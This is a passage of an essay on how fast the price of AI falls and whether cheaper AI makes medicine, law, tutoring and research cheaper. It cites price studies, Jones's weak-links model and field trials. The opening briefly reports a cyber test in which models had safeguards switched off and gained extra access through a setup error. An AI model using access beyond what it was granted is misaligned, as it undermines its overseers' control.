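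This is a threshold effect of the kind the wage argument describes, since an attack that recently required skilled people now costs less than hiring them for a few hours. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The result therefore doesn't show that an OpenAI customer could do the same to a real company. Still, defenders can't rely on safeguards, because other developers may leave them out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

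The findings in cryptography came closest to a shock. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the discovery changed the security of systems that nobody had touched. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that governments had already approved to resist quantum computers.

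Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had said three days earlier that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice on the same day called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The Record reported that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

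Markets were unsettled because bitcoin owners authorise payments with a form of cryptography that the companies neither named nor ruled out. Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in bitcoin's price in early December. The Rupture Brief reported that on the day of the companies' statement, the price rose about 3%, from $43,300 to $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

The best reply is that the system worked. The companies told the government before the public, and replacement standards were ready. They also brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which shows that organisations can hurry when they have to. But Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual money and expertise, and a small hospital or water company would find that schedule harder to keep. The orderly response also depended on who made the discovery, because a criminal group that found the same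 weaknesses would not have warned anyone.

### Why the politics might not be gentle

The political forecaster Nate Silver answered Altman in the essay *The Singularity Won't Be Gentle* (2026). He argues that if AI is even half as transformative as Silicon Valley assumes, it will change politics permanently, and that both politicians and technologists underestimate this. He thinks technology executives are bad at politics, and that promising abundance after superintelligence won't reassure people who expect to lose their jobs first. He also thinks that many people on the American left have dismissed AI as hype, so they will react more strongly when they recognise its effects.

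Silver emphasizes that AI threatens writers, lawyers, designers and other educated professionals early on, whereas industrial automation mostly hurt factory workers. Professionals are better placed to influence newspapers, parties and courts, so a modest loss of jobs among them could cause a large political reaction. This could happen without superintelligence or even high unemployment, since people can vote on what they expect to happen.

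In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, however, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and argues that societies eventually learned to govern each of these disruptions through new norms and institutions. He suggests watching whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or become overwhelmed within months. The precedents support his claim that societies adapt, but some adaptations took decades. Printing helped to cause the Reformation, and people suffered in the religious wars that followed. Silver's prediction is about that period of adjustment, so later stability would not refute it.

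A stronger objection is that political conflict can slow AI down. Angry professionals might win rules that protect their jobs, and the economic shock would then be smaller than the political one.

### Very fast but not instant

Amodei expects AI to spread through the economy much faster than any earlier technology, without taking decades, but not instantly. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he described two exponential curves, one for what the models can do and a slightly later one for their spread.

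His evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which grew roughly tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and close to $10 billion in 2025. He also said that an individual programmer or a small start-up can begin using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, almost at once, while a large company needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and its managers have to explain the product to thousands of employees. Large companies therefore adopt it months later than start-ups do, which is still fast by their standards.

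The best reply is that revenue shows what customers buy but is weak evidence of how much their work has changed. A firm can spend ten times as much on AI while its staff, products and procedures stay the same. Tenfold annual growth also can't last long, because three more years of it would have taken Anthropic's revenue from $10 billion to $10 trillion, about a third of the American economy. Amodei expected growth to slow for this reason.

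Even his middle course could overwhelm institutions. In May 2025 he warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. If a new kind of agent took two years to spread through an industry, managers in that industry might find the pace comfortable, but a student who had just begun a four-year degree to enter it would graduate two years after the change was complete.

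## How fast the price of AI is falling

The cases for sudden access and for abrupt disruption both depend on how fast AI gets cheaper. Published estimates of the price decline range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of the gap arises because researchers have tracked different prices, including those of a token, a correct answer and the best answer available, which have changed at different rates.

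### The cheapest way to reach a given score

In March 2025 Epoch AI reported that the price of matching an older model's benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. For each of six benchmarks, its researchers listed the cheapest models that later matched the older model's score and fitted a trend to their prices per token. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

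The highest rate is based on very little data and appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and seven months later Microsoft's small model Phi 4 reached the same score for $0.12. The trend line through four models falls 53-fold in those seven months, or about 900-fold if extended to a full year. Epoch AI has since called this analysis less than ideal evidence, because it didn't account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to models that had trained on the test questions.

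Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmarks instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the model's price at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

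Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 1 at a score of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%, so the equation treats the steps from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 90% as equal. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price of a given score changes each year. With natural logarithms, a value of −2 would mean that the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

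The study's estimate of a five- to tenfold fall each year is best supported for the science questions, with 138 prices for 93 models, and least supported for programming, with 21 prices for 19 models. Putting the dominated models back in almost halved the estimated decline.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. Anyone with the right hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore divided the fall in open-weight models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. If open-weight models became 4.2 times cheaper in a year and hardware 1.4 times cheaper, for example, algorithms would account for the remaining factor of three, which is about what they estimated per year. The rest of the overall decline came from cheaper hardware and from competition, which can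 reduce sellers' profit margins only to zero.

The price of strong performance fell much faster than the price of weak performance. On the science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 a year for the lowest.

Roodman and Bye found something similar when they tracked how the price of a given performance level changed after it was first reached. Their average fall of 13-fold a year covers five benchmarks, with falls of 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. But the price of a newly reached level fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

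This slowdown matters for forecasts. Suppose a new capability gets 66% cheaper in its first quarter, and the quarterly fall then shrinks evenly to 32% after two years and stays there. The price would fall about 360-fold in the first two years, compared with 169-fold at a constant rate of 13-fold a year. After five years it would have fallen 37,000-fold, a tenth of what the constant rate implies. A new capability could therefore become cheap sooner than the average rate suggests, while the price of one that has been around for years may not fall much further.

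*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by CatalystNeuro, estimates a faster fall, with a given level of AI costing a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. It uses measured costs per task, but deserves less weight than the research papers because it comes from a consultancy.

### The price of the models on sale

Other researchers who studied the whole market instead of its cheapest edge found much slower declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted curves of the form P(t) = P₀e^(−λt) to 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026. On such a curve, the price halves every ln 2/λ years. This half-life was 1.10 years (a fall of 47% a year) for cheap models, which cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, and 1.55 years (36% a year) for mid-priced ones.

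The curve explained only 3% of the variation in prices among flagship models, which cost more than $5. This is partly because reasoning models cost between 19 and 83 times as much as other models in three of the four quarters that Du compared. In the remaining quarter, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the premium reflected market power more than cost, although DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss.

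Grouping models by price hides part of the decline. Suppose two flagships cost $6 and $30 and two mid-priced models cost $1 and $2. If the $6 model's price drops to $4, it moves to the middle group. The flagship average then rises from $18 to $30 and the middle average from $1.50 to $2.33, even though the only change was a price cut. Du's prices fell faster when compared across groups. GPT-3 cost $60 in 2020, while the far better Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in early 2025, so the price fell almost fourfold a year.

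Zhu avoids this problem by estimating each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks. The index combines these estimates with 21,024 list prices in the following equation:

log(price) = α + β · capability + month effect

The month effect shows how the price of an equally capable model changes over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. But those models also became much more capable, which at the going price of capability would have raised the average log price by 0.58 a year. The log price of an equally capable model therefore fell by 0.51 a year, which means its price fell by about 40% a year.

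That estimate is sensitive to how far apart the capability scale places the models. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale worked differently for newer models, perhaps because those models had seen the questions in training. Without those six, the ranking of models barely changes, but the estimated fall shrinks to around 30% a year. If Zhu keeps all ten and treats the capability scores as exact, the estimated fall grows to 59% a year. An earlier version of the paper reported 52% because its prices for the final month came from a different kind of source.

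Zhu's index also didn't fall between January and July 2026. The margin of error includes anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, so this is weak evidence that the decline has stopped.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they describe different buyers. A firm that bought one model in January 2025 and never switched would have seen its list price fall by about 7% a year. A firm that paid the average price for its chosen level of capability would have seen the 40% annual fall in Zhu's index. Only a firm that kept testing new models and always moved to the cheapest one that could do the job would have seen something like the five- to thirteenfold falls that Gundlach, Roodman and their colleagues report.

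Zhu's index also gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. In a related calculation for 56 models with usage records in 2025, prices fell sevenfold over the year when all models were weighted equally and 22-fold when they were weighted by use. Both figures are uncertain and cover a single marketplace, but they suggest that the prices people pay have fallen faster than listed prices.

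Measuring the price per answer instead of per token also changes the estimate. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each token cost more, but Epoch AI calculated that the total cost still fell about threefold in those eight months. Token prices alone would have suggested that AI was getting more expensive. They can also overstate the fall in price, because some reasoning models have low list prices but use many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimated rates of decline are lower than Epoch AI's first estimates.

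The rates diverge enormously over five years, as the next table shows. It starts with a task that costs $1,000 today.

| Estimate | Fall in one year | Fall in five years | Price of the task after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 370,000-fold | 0.3 cents |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 1 cent |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 3,125-fold | 32 cents |
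| Du, cheap models | 1.9-fold | 23-fold | $43 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 13-fold | $78 |

None of these figures is a forecast, and the falls in the first rows would probably slow as the capability aged. For many purposes, though, the differences among the top three rows matter little, because a task that costs 32 cents is nearly as affordable as one that costs a cent. The important disagreement is between the threshold studies and the market-wide ones. The threshold studies are the better guide for a well-defined task that a buyer can test, because that buyer has a strong reason to switch to a cheaper model. Switching is riskier when the quality of the work is hard to judge, so the price a buyer pays for such work will fall more slowly.

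### Altman's 150-fold example

Altman's rule that prices fall tenfold a year matches the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, had earlier called the rule a fairly good approximation, but warned that models may have trained on the benchmark the firm used.

List prices fell far less than the 150-fold drop in price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that he gives as his main example. According to Du, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at its launch and GPT-4o cost $5, a sixfold fall. Epoch AI's figures, which include output tokens, are $37.50 and $7.50, a fivefold fall.

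The number makes sense if Altman meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released two months after GPT-4o. Its price in Epoch AI's data was $0.26, 144 times lower than GPT-4's. The comparison is reasonable for some purposes, because GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' preferences, but it scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The yearly rate at which prices fall can depend heavily on which two models are compared. A comparison using GPT-4o gives a fall of four- to fivefold a year, while one using GPT-4o mini gives about 40-fold, so neither by itself supports the rule that prices fall tenfold a year.

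### Does the best AI cost more each year?

All these estimates hold the quality of the work fixed or adjust for it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what happens to the cost of work at the limit of what AI can do. He started from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. He divided the cost of doing such a task by its length to get an hourly cost to compare with a wage.

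Ord took his data from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending on tokens. At first, extra spending extends the horizon more than proportionally. Ord calls the point where this stops the "sweet spot", and the model's hourly cost is lowest there. He places the saturation point further on, where 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

At the task lengths where they are most cost-effective, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks it would fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord compared performance near these limits to Formula 1, which shows what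 cars can do but not what people can practically drive.

Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, that he hadn't plotted costs against release dates, and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the expensive o1.

Ord's method also has a deeper problem, because it divides the most a model may spend on any task by the model's time horizon, which is the length of a middling task. Suppose a model can solve one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few four-hour tasks for $10 each. Raising its spending limit from $1 to $10 per task lets it solve those longer tasks, and might increase its time horizon from 1 hour to 1.6 hours. Ord's method then gives an hourly cost of $10/1.6, or $6.25, although the model solves tasks of either length for $2.50 an hour or less.

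METR's published token counts suggest that this error is large. At market prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Successful runs near each frontier model's time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share has not trended upward across successive models. Even if a buyer spends no more than 1/32 of the human cost on any task, the length of task that models can do doubles about every three months.

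These figures are also imperfect. They depend on an assumption about how tokens divide between input and output, and models probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. If half the attempts fail, the buyer pays for about two attempts per success, plus the work of checking the results. Even so, a cost of 3% leaves a lot of room for error, and the evidence against a rising hourly cost is stronger than Ord's evidence for it.

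The cost of a single task at the limit of AI's ability can still rise quickly. If tasks double in length every three months and AI costs a constant 3% of the human price, that cost rises 16-fold a year. This is within the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise that Gundlach and colleagues found in the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI. Gundlach and colleagues also found that higher spending accounted for about half of the measured progress on the science questions, but much less in mathematics and programming.

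### Cheaper and dearer at the same time

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI pointed out that every model in his analysis had been among the best when it came out, and the cost of using the best model at launch is a poor guide to what the same ability will cost later. Costs fall because developers can train smaller models on a strong model's answers and train models to reason more concisely, and because each generation of chips does more computation per dollar. If building a complicated web application cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the price would drop to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two at Epoch AI's fastest rate of decline.

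A simple example shows how both trends can hold at once. Suppose the best AI each year costs three times as much per task as the previous year's best did at launch, while the price of any given level of ability falls to a fifth each year. Both rates are at the low end of the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues found.

| Level of ability | This year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
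| This year's best | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Next year's best | Not available | $30 | $6 |
| The best the year after | Not available | Not available | $90 |

A buyer who stays at this year's level of ability pays 96% less after two years, while one who insists on the best pays nine times as much. Whether "the price of AI" has fallen or risen therefore depends on which level is being bought. The second buyer gets more ability for the money, but only some work needs it. Looking for flaws in a bank's software might, but summarising an email doesn't.

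There is also a delay between when AI can first do a task and when most buyers can afford it. For an ordinary customer who would pay at most $10, the $90 task becomes affordable after 16 months if prices fall fivefold a year, and after more than four years at Zhu's rate. Ord is therefore right at either rate to warn that practical use will lag behind the headline results, but the lag is short at the faster rate.

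Epoch AI gives reasons why the fall in prices could slow. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to work well as an agent, no matter how its developer trains it. Small models that learn from larger ones also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The price of doing well on benchmarks may therefore fall faster than the price of dependable work.

### Token prices, chip rents and the Jevons effect

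During 2026, the average price that business customers paid per token fell by about half, while rents for AI chips rose. Chips are the main thing a seller needs to produce tokens, but a seller can pay more for each chip and still charge less per token if each chip produces more tokens.

Newer hardware has helped lower the price of AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 3 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost $1. If the rent rises by 20% and output rises by a factor of 1.8, the cost falls to 67 cents. Better software can lower it further.

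Sellers can also cut prices by accepting smaller profits or larger losses. Either this or technical progress could make token prices fall while rents rise, so these two indexes can't show how much of the decline is due to technical progress. The token averages also reflect customers' switching to cheaper options, which an index of list prices such as Zhu's would miss.

Rents rose even though capacity grew so fast, which means that demand grew even faster. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The Jevons effect is a rise in the total use of a resource after people learn to use it more efficiently. For AI, the resource is computing power, and the effect would occur if cheaper answers led people to ask for so many more that they needed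 more chips than before.

In the simplest model, use is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price of a unit of AI work and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Spending is then proportional to P^(1−ε). Suppose the price halves. If ε is 0.5, use rises by 41% and spending falls by 29%. If ε is 1, use doubles and spending stays the same. If ε is 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and spending rises by 41%. If chip rents stayed fixed, demand for chips would change in proportion to spending.

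Most of the evidence suggests that demand for AI rises strongly as its price falls. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply.

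But the companies' spending includes the cost of training new models, and people also use AI more because it has improved, so these figures can't isolate the effect of price. American businesses used more tokens in August and September 2026 while their spending stayed flat, which is what the model predicts in the borderline case where ε is 1. Two months is too short to establish much.

In Britain, the price of light fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, but people used so much more of it that spending per person roughly doubled. Some of that growth came from rising incomes, because richer people would have bought more light even at the old price. If AI follows the same pattern, a company's total AI bill will be a poor guide to whether AI is getting cheaper. Strong growth in demand could also slow the fall in AI prices for a while, because a shortage of chips keeps the cost of renting them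 high.

### What data would settle the rate

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the most direct measure of the cost of a given level of performance, but it covers only mathematics, science and games of skill. Zhu has much broader data on prices but only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026. Zhu concludes that these data can't show whether the price of a completed task has fallen. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI data, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold rate.

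A better measure would work like a consumer price index. Researchers would choose a fixed basket of real jobs, such as reviewing a contract or repairing a program, and keep the details secret so that developers couldn't train models on them. Every month they would buy the cheapest version of each job that met a fixed standard, and record the tokens, failed attempts and price after discounts. Experts who didn't know which model had done the work would judge whether it passed. Researchers would report easy and difficult jobs separately to show whether prices fall fastest for the newest abilities. Companies would also have to disclose their own costs so that researchers could separate technical progress from shrinking margins.

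The leading estimates differ so much that researchers could soon start to distinguish between them using such an index. After six months, a basket that cost $100 at the start would cost about $77 at Zhu's rate and $28 at Roodman and Bye's. Since prices tend to drop in steps when new models arrive, the researchers would probably need a year or two of data to be confident of the trend.

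## Whether cheaper AI makes the finished good cheap

Suppose the patient in the earlier second-opinion example also needs a scan, so the costs that AI doesn't reduce rise from $20 to $200, and everything else stays the same.

| Year | Expert part | Total with the scan | Share who can buy with the scan | Share who can buy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,200 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | $100 | $300 | 4% | 19% |
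| 2 | $10 | $210 | 8% | 70% |
| 3 | $1 | $201 | 8% | 81% |

With the scan, access levels off at about 8%. Another tenfold fall in the cost of AI would add about a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the other costs to $100 would raise access to 24%, so by year 3 a cheaper scanner would help far more people than a cheaper model.

How much cheaper AI can make a good depends on the cost share, the part of the good's cost that goes on work AI can do. If that share is s and AI makes the work k times cheaper, the good costs 1 − s + s/k of what it did before. However large k becomes, the cost can't fall below 1 − s of its original level. Expert work was 98% of the cost in the original example, so the service could become at most about 50 times cheaper. For the scan, the share is 83% and the limit is about six times cheaper. At a share of 50%, even free AI would only halve the cost.

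### Baumol's cost disease

The remaining costs may rise. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that performing a string quartet took as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, yet musicians' pay had risen along with everyone else's. In what economists call Baumol's cost disease, wages rise in jobs where productivity hasn't grown, because employers there have to compete for workers with employers whose productivity has.

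Suppose a factory worker and a nurse both earn $20 an hour. Making a lamp takes an hour, as does a home visit. New machines then double the factory worker's output, and the factory raises its pay to $40. Clinics have to pay about $40 too, or their nurses will leave. A lamp still costs $20 in wages, but a visit now costs $40. Someone whose pay has doubled can buy as many visits as before, while a pensioner on a fixed income can afford half as many.

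If wages made up the whole $200 in the second-opinion example and rose by 3% a year, that cost would reach $269 after ten years. Access would fall from 8% to about 5% if people's spending limits stayed the same.

Baumol's cost disease depends on wages rising elsewhere in the economy, and AI might not raise them. If AI displaced office workers and many of them retrained as nurses, nurses' pay could fall and home visits could become cheaper. Patients would gain, partly at the nurses' expense.

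### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. American growth stayed at about 2% a year throughout, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. Jones attributes this to weak links, tasks whose shortcomings hold back the whole product. In 1986 the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, regardless of the quality of its other parts.

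Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model of the economy. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 1/2 and all tasks matter equally, because output is then the harmonic mean of the productivity of each task:

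output = 1 / (average of 1/productivity)

Average speed on a journey works the same way. A driver who covers 100 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour needs two hours. If she could teleport across half the distance, the rest would still take an hour, so her average speed would only double. The table shows the same effect in an economy where AI makes some tasks infinitely productive.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
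|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that displaced workers are as good at their new tasks as the people already doing them. A programmer who becomes a nurse probably won't be as good as experienced nurses, at least for some years, so the true values lie between those in the two columns.

Infinite productivity is a generous assumption, but a tenfold improvement gives nearly the same result when half the tasks are automated. Output would rise 1.8-fold if workers stay put, close to the maximum of two. With 99% of tasks automated, the same improvement would raise output 9.2-fold, far below the maximum of 100. Making AI very cheap therefore adds much more to output once AI can do nearly everything.

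In the same model, output grows slowly at first and faster later. Suppose AI perfectly automates another tenth of the original tasks every year and no workers leave. Output grows by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth. A forecast based on the first few years would badly underestimate growth in the last few, even though automation never sped up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the same pattern, with more of the growth coming at the end when it is harder to substitute one task for another.

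Jones and Tonetti use a lower σ of 0.3 for their main estimates, which means weak links limit output more. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and they calculate that infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If productivity were infinite in all the cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18%. The gain would be 50% at a σ of 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

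They also simulate how automation feeds back into research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that version of the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will, in the blogger's view, come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. This disagreement with Jones is more about timing than about the model, which also produces explosive growth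 once the last weak link is removed.

The estimates rest on thin data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks each industry had automated in the past, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If those figures are halved, their lower estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

A more basic difficulty is that people can change what goes into a good. Live quartet performances are still expensive, but anyone can hear a recording of one for almost nothing. A recording is a different good, but most listeners accept it as a substitute. Whether cheap AI makes medicine or education cheap therefore depends on whether people accept a version that leaves out the expensive parts.

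### Medicine

Khosla puts American doctors' pay at $300 billion a year, about 6% of the $5.3 trillion the country spent on health in 2024. If AI did all the doctors' work for free and nothing else changed, health spending would fall by about 6%. Better advice might save more by avoiding useless treatment, or it might raise spending by finding more illnesses to treat.

Advice on its own is already cheap, but people don't always benefit from it. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The AI models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used search engines or other usual methods. Some participants left important symptoms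 out of what they told the models. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

Most studies in real clinics have kept a doctor involved. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) describes Google's test of its medical AI, AMIE, in a primary care clinic. AMIE took the histories of 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Because the study had no comparison group and a physician watched every chat, it couldn't show that AI makes a visit cheaper.

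Kenya has larger studies. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians made the decisions and received feedback on them from an AI tool. Over nearly 40,000 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that decision support from ChatGPT-4o in Kenyan primary care did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. Both findings can be true, since many patients recover even after a mistake. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence about what AI could now do.

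Utah is testing prescription renewals without a doctor, using a chatbot from the start-up Doctronic. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Politico reported in January 2026 that a renewal cost $4, that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that the company had bought malpractice insurance for its AI. Utah's medical board wants the pilot halted, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026).

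Renewals suit AI unusually well because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and the patient needs no examination. The main obstacle was getting the state's permission. Once the state gave it, the price of a renewal fell to a few dollars. The waiver did not lower the price of the drugs.

### Law

AI speeds up legal drafting. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), 127 law students did six realistic tasks, some with AI and some without. AI raised their productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks, depending on the task and the tool. One of the two tools, a general reasoning model, also led to more invented material in their work.

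Clients may not see the savings. A firm that bills by the hour and halves the hours on a job also halves its revenue from that job, so it has to raise its rates or find more work to make up the loss. The Thomson Reuters Institute reported that American firms raised their rates by about 7% in 2025. Clients didn't necessarily pay more for each finished job, since the number of hours may have fallen, but the increase gives no sign that prices collapsed.

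For people who can't afford a lawyer, the rules on who may give legal advice matter more. Upsolve, an American charity, wanted to train non-lawyers as volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection lawsuits on a one-page form. In September 2025 a federal appeals court overturned an order that had protected the volunteers from prosecution for practising law without a licence. The form requires little expertise, so cheaper expertise wouldn't have solved the charity's problem. AI companies have more freedom if they sell general information, but they can't promise much. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", requiring it to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a real lawyer.

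Courts also have limited capacity. If a judge can hear 100 cases a week and cheap drafting raises the number of new claims from 100 to 200 a week, the queue grows by 100 cases every week. Tenants would have better documents but wait longer for a decision, which helps those who want to delay an eviction and hurts those who need repairs.

### Tutoring

An AI tutor costs very little. Khan Academy, an educational charity, charges American families $4 a month for Khanmigo, less than many private tutors charge for a few minutes.

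The trials show that access to AI doesn't automatically lead to learning. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a World Bank programme in Nigeria in which secondary-school students used a GPT-4 chatbot after school for six weeks. Teachers guided the sessions, and schools supplied the computers. The students' scores on a test of English, AI and digital skills rose by 0.31 standard deviations compared with students outside the programme, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so part of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

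Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm but didn't raise exam scores.

Learning takes work that AI can't do for the student, and many students don't do it. Laurence Holt found in *Education Next* in 2024 that only about 5% of students used popular online mathematics programmes for as long as the developers recommended. Cheap tutoring is therefore most likely to produce a jump in learning among people who are already motivated, or in schools that set aside time and staff for it.

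### Science after ideas become cheap

Research is a good test of the weak-links model, because scientists already use AI heavily and some of their work is physical. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists, who said they saved nearly seven hours a week on average with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Google, which sells AI, led the study, and recruiting through online panels may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

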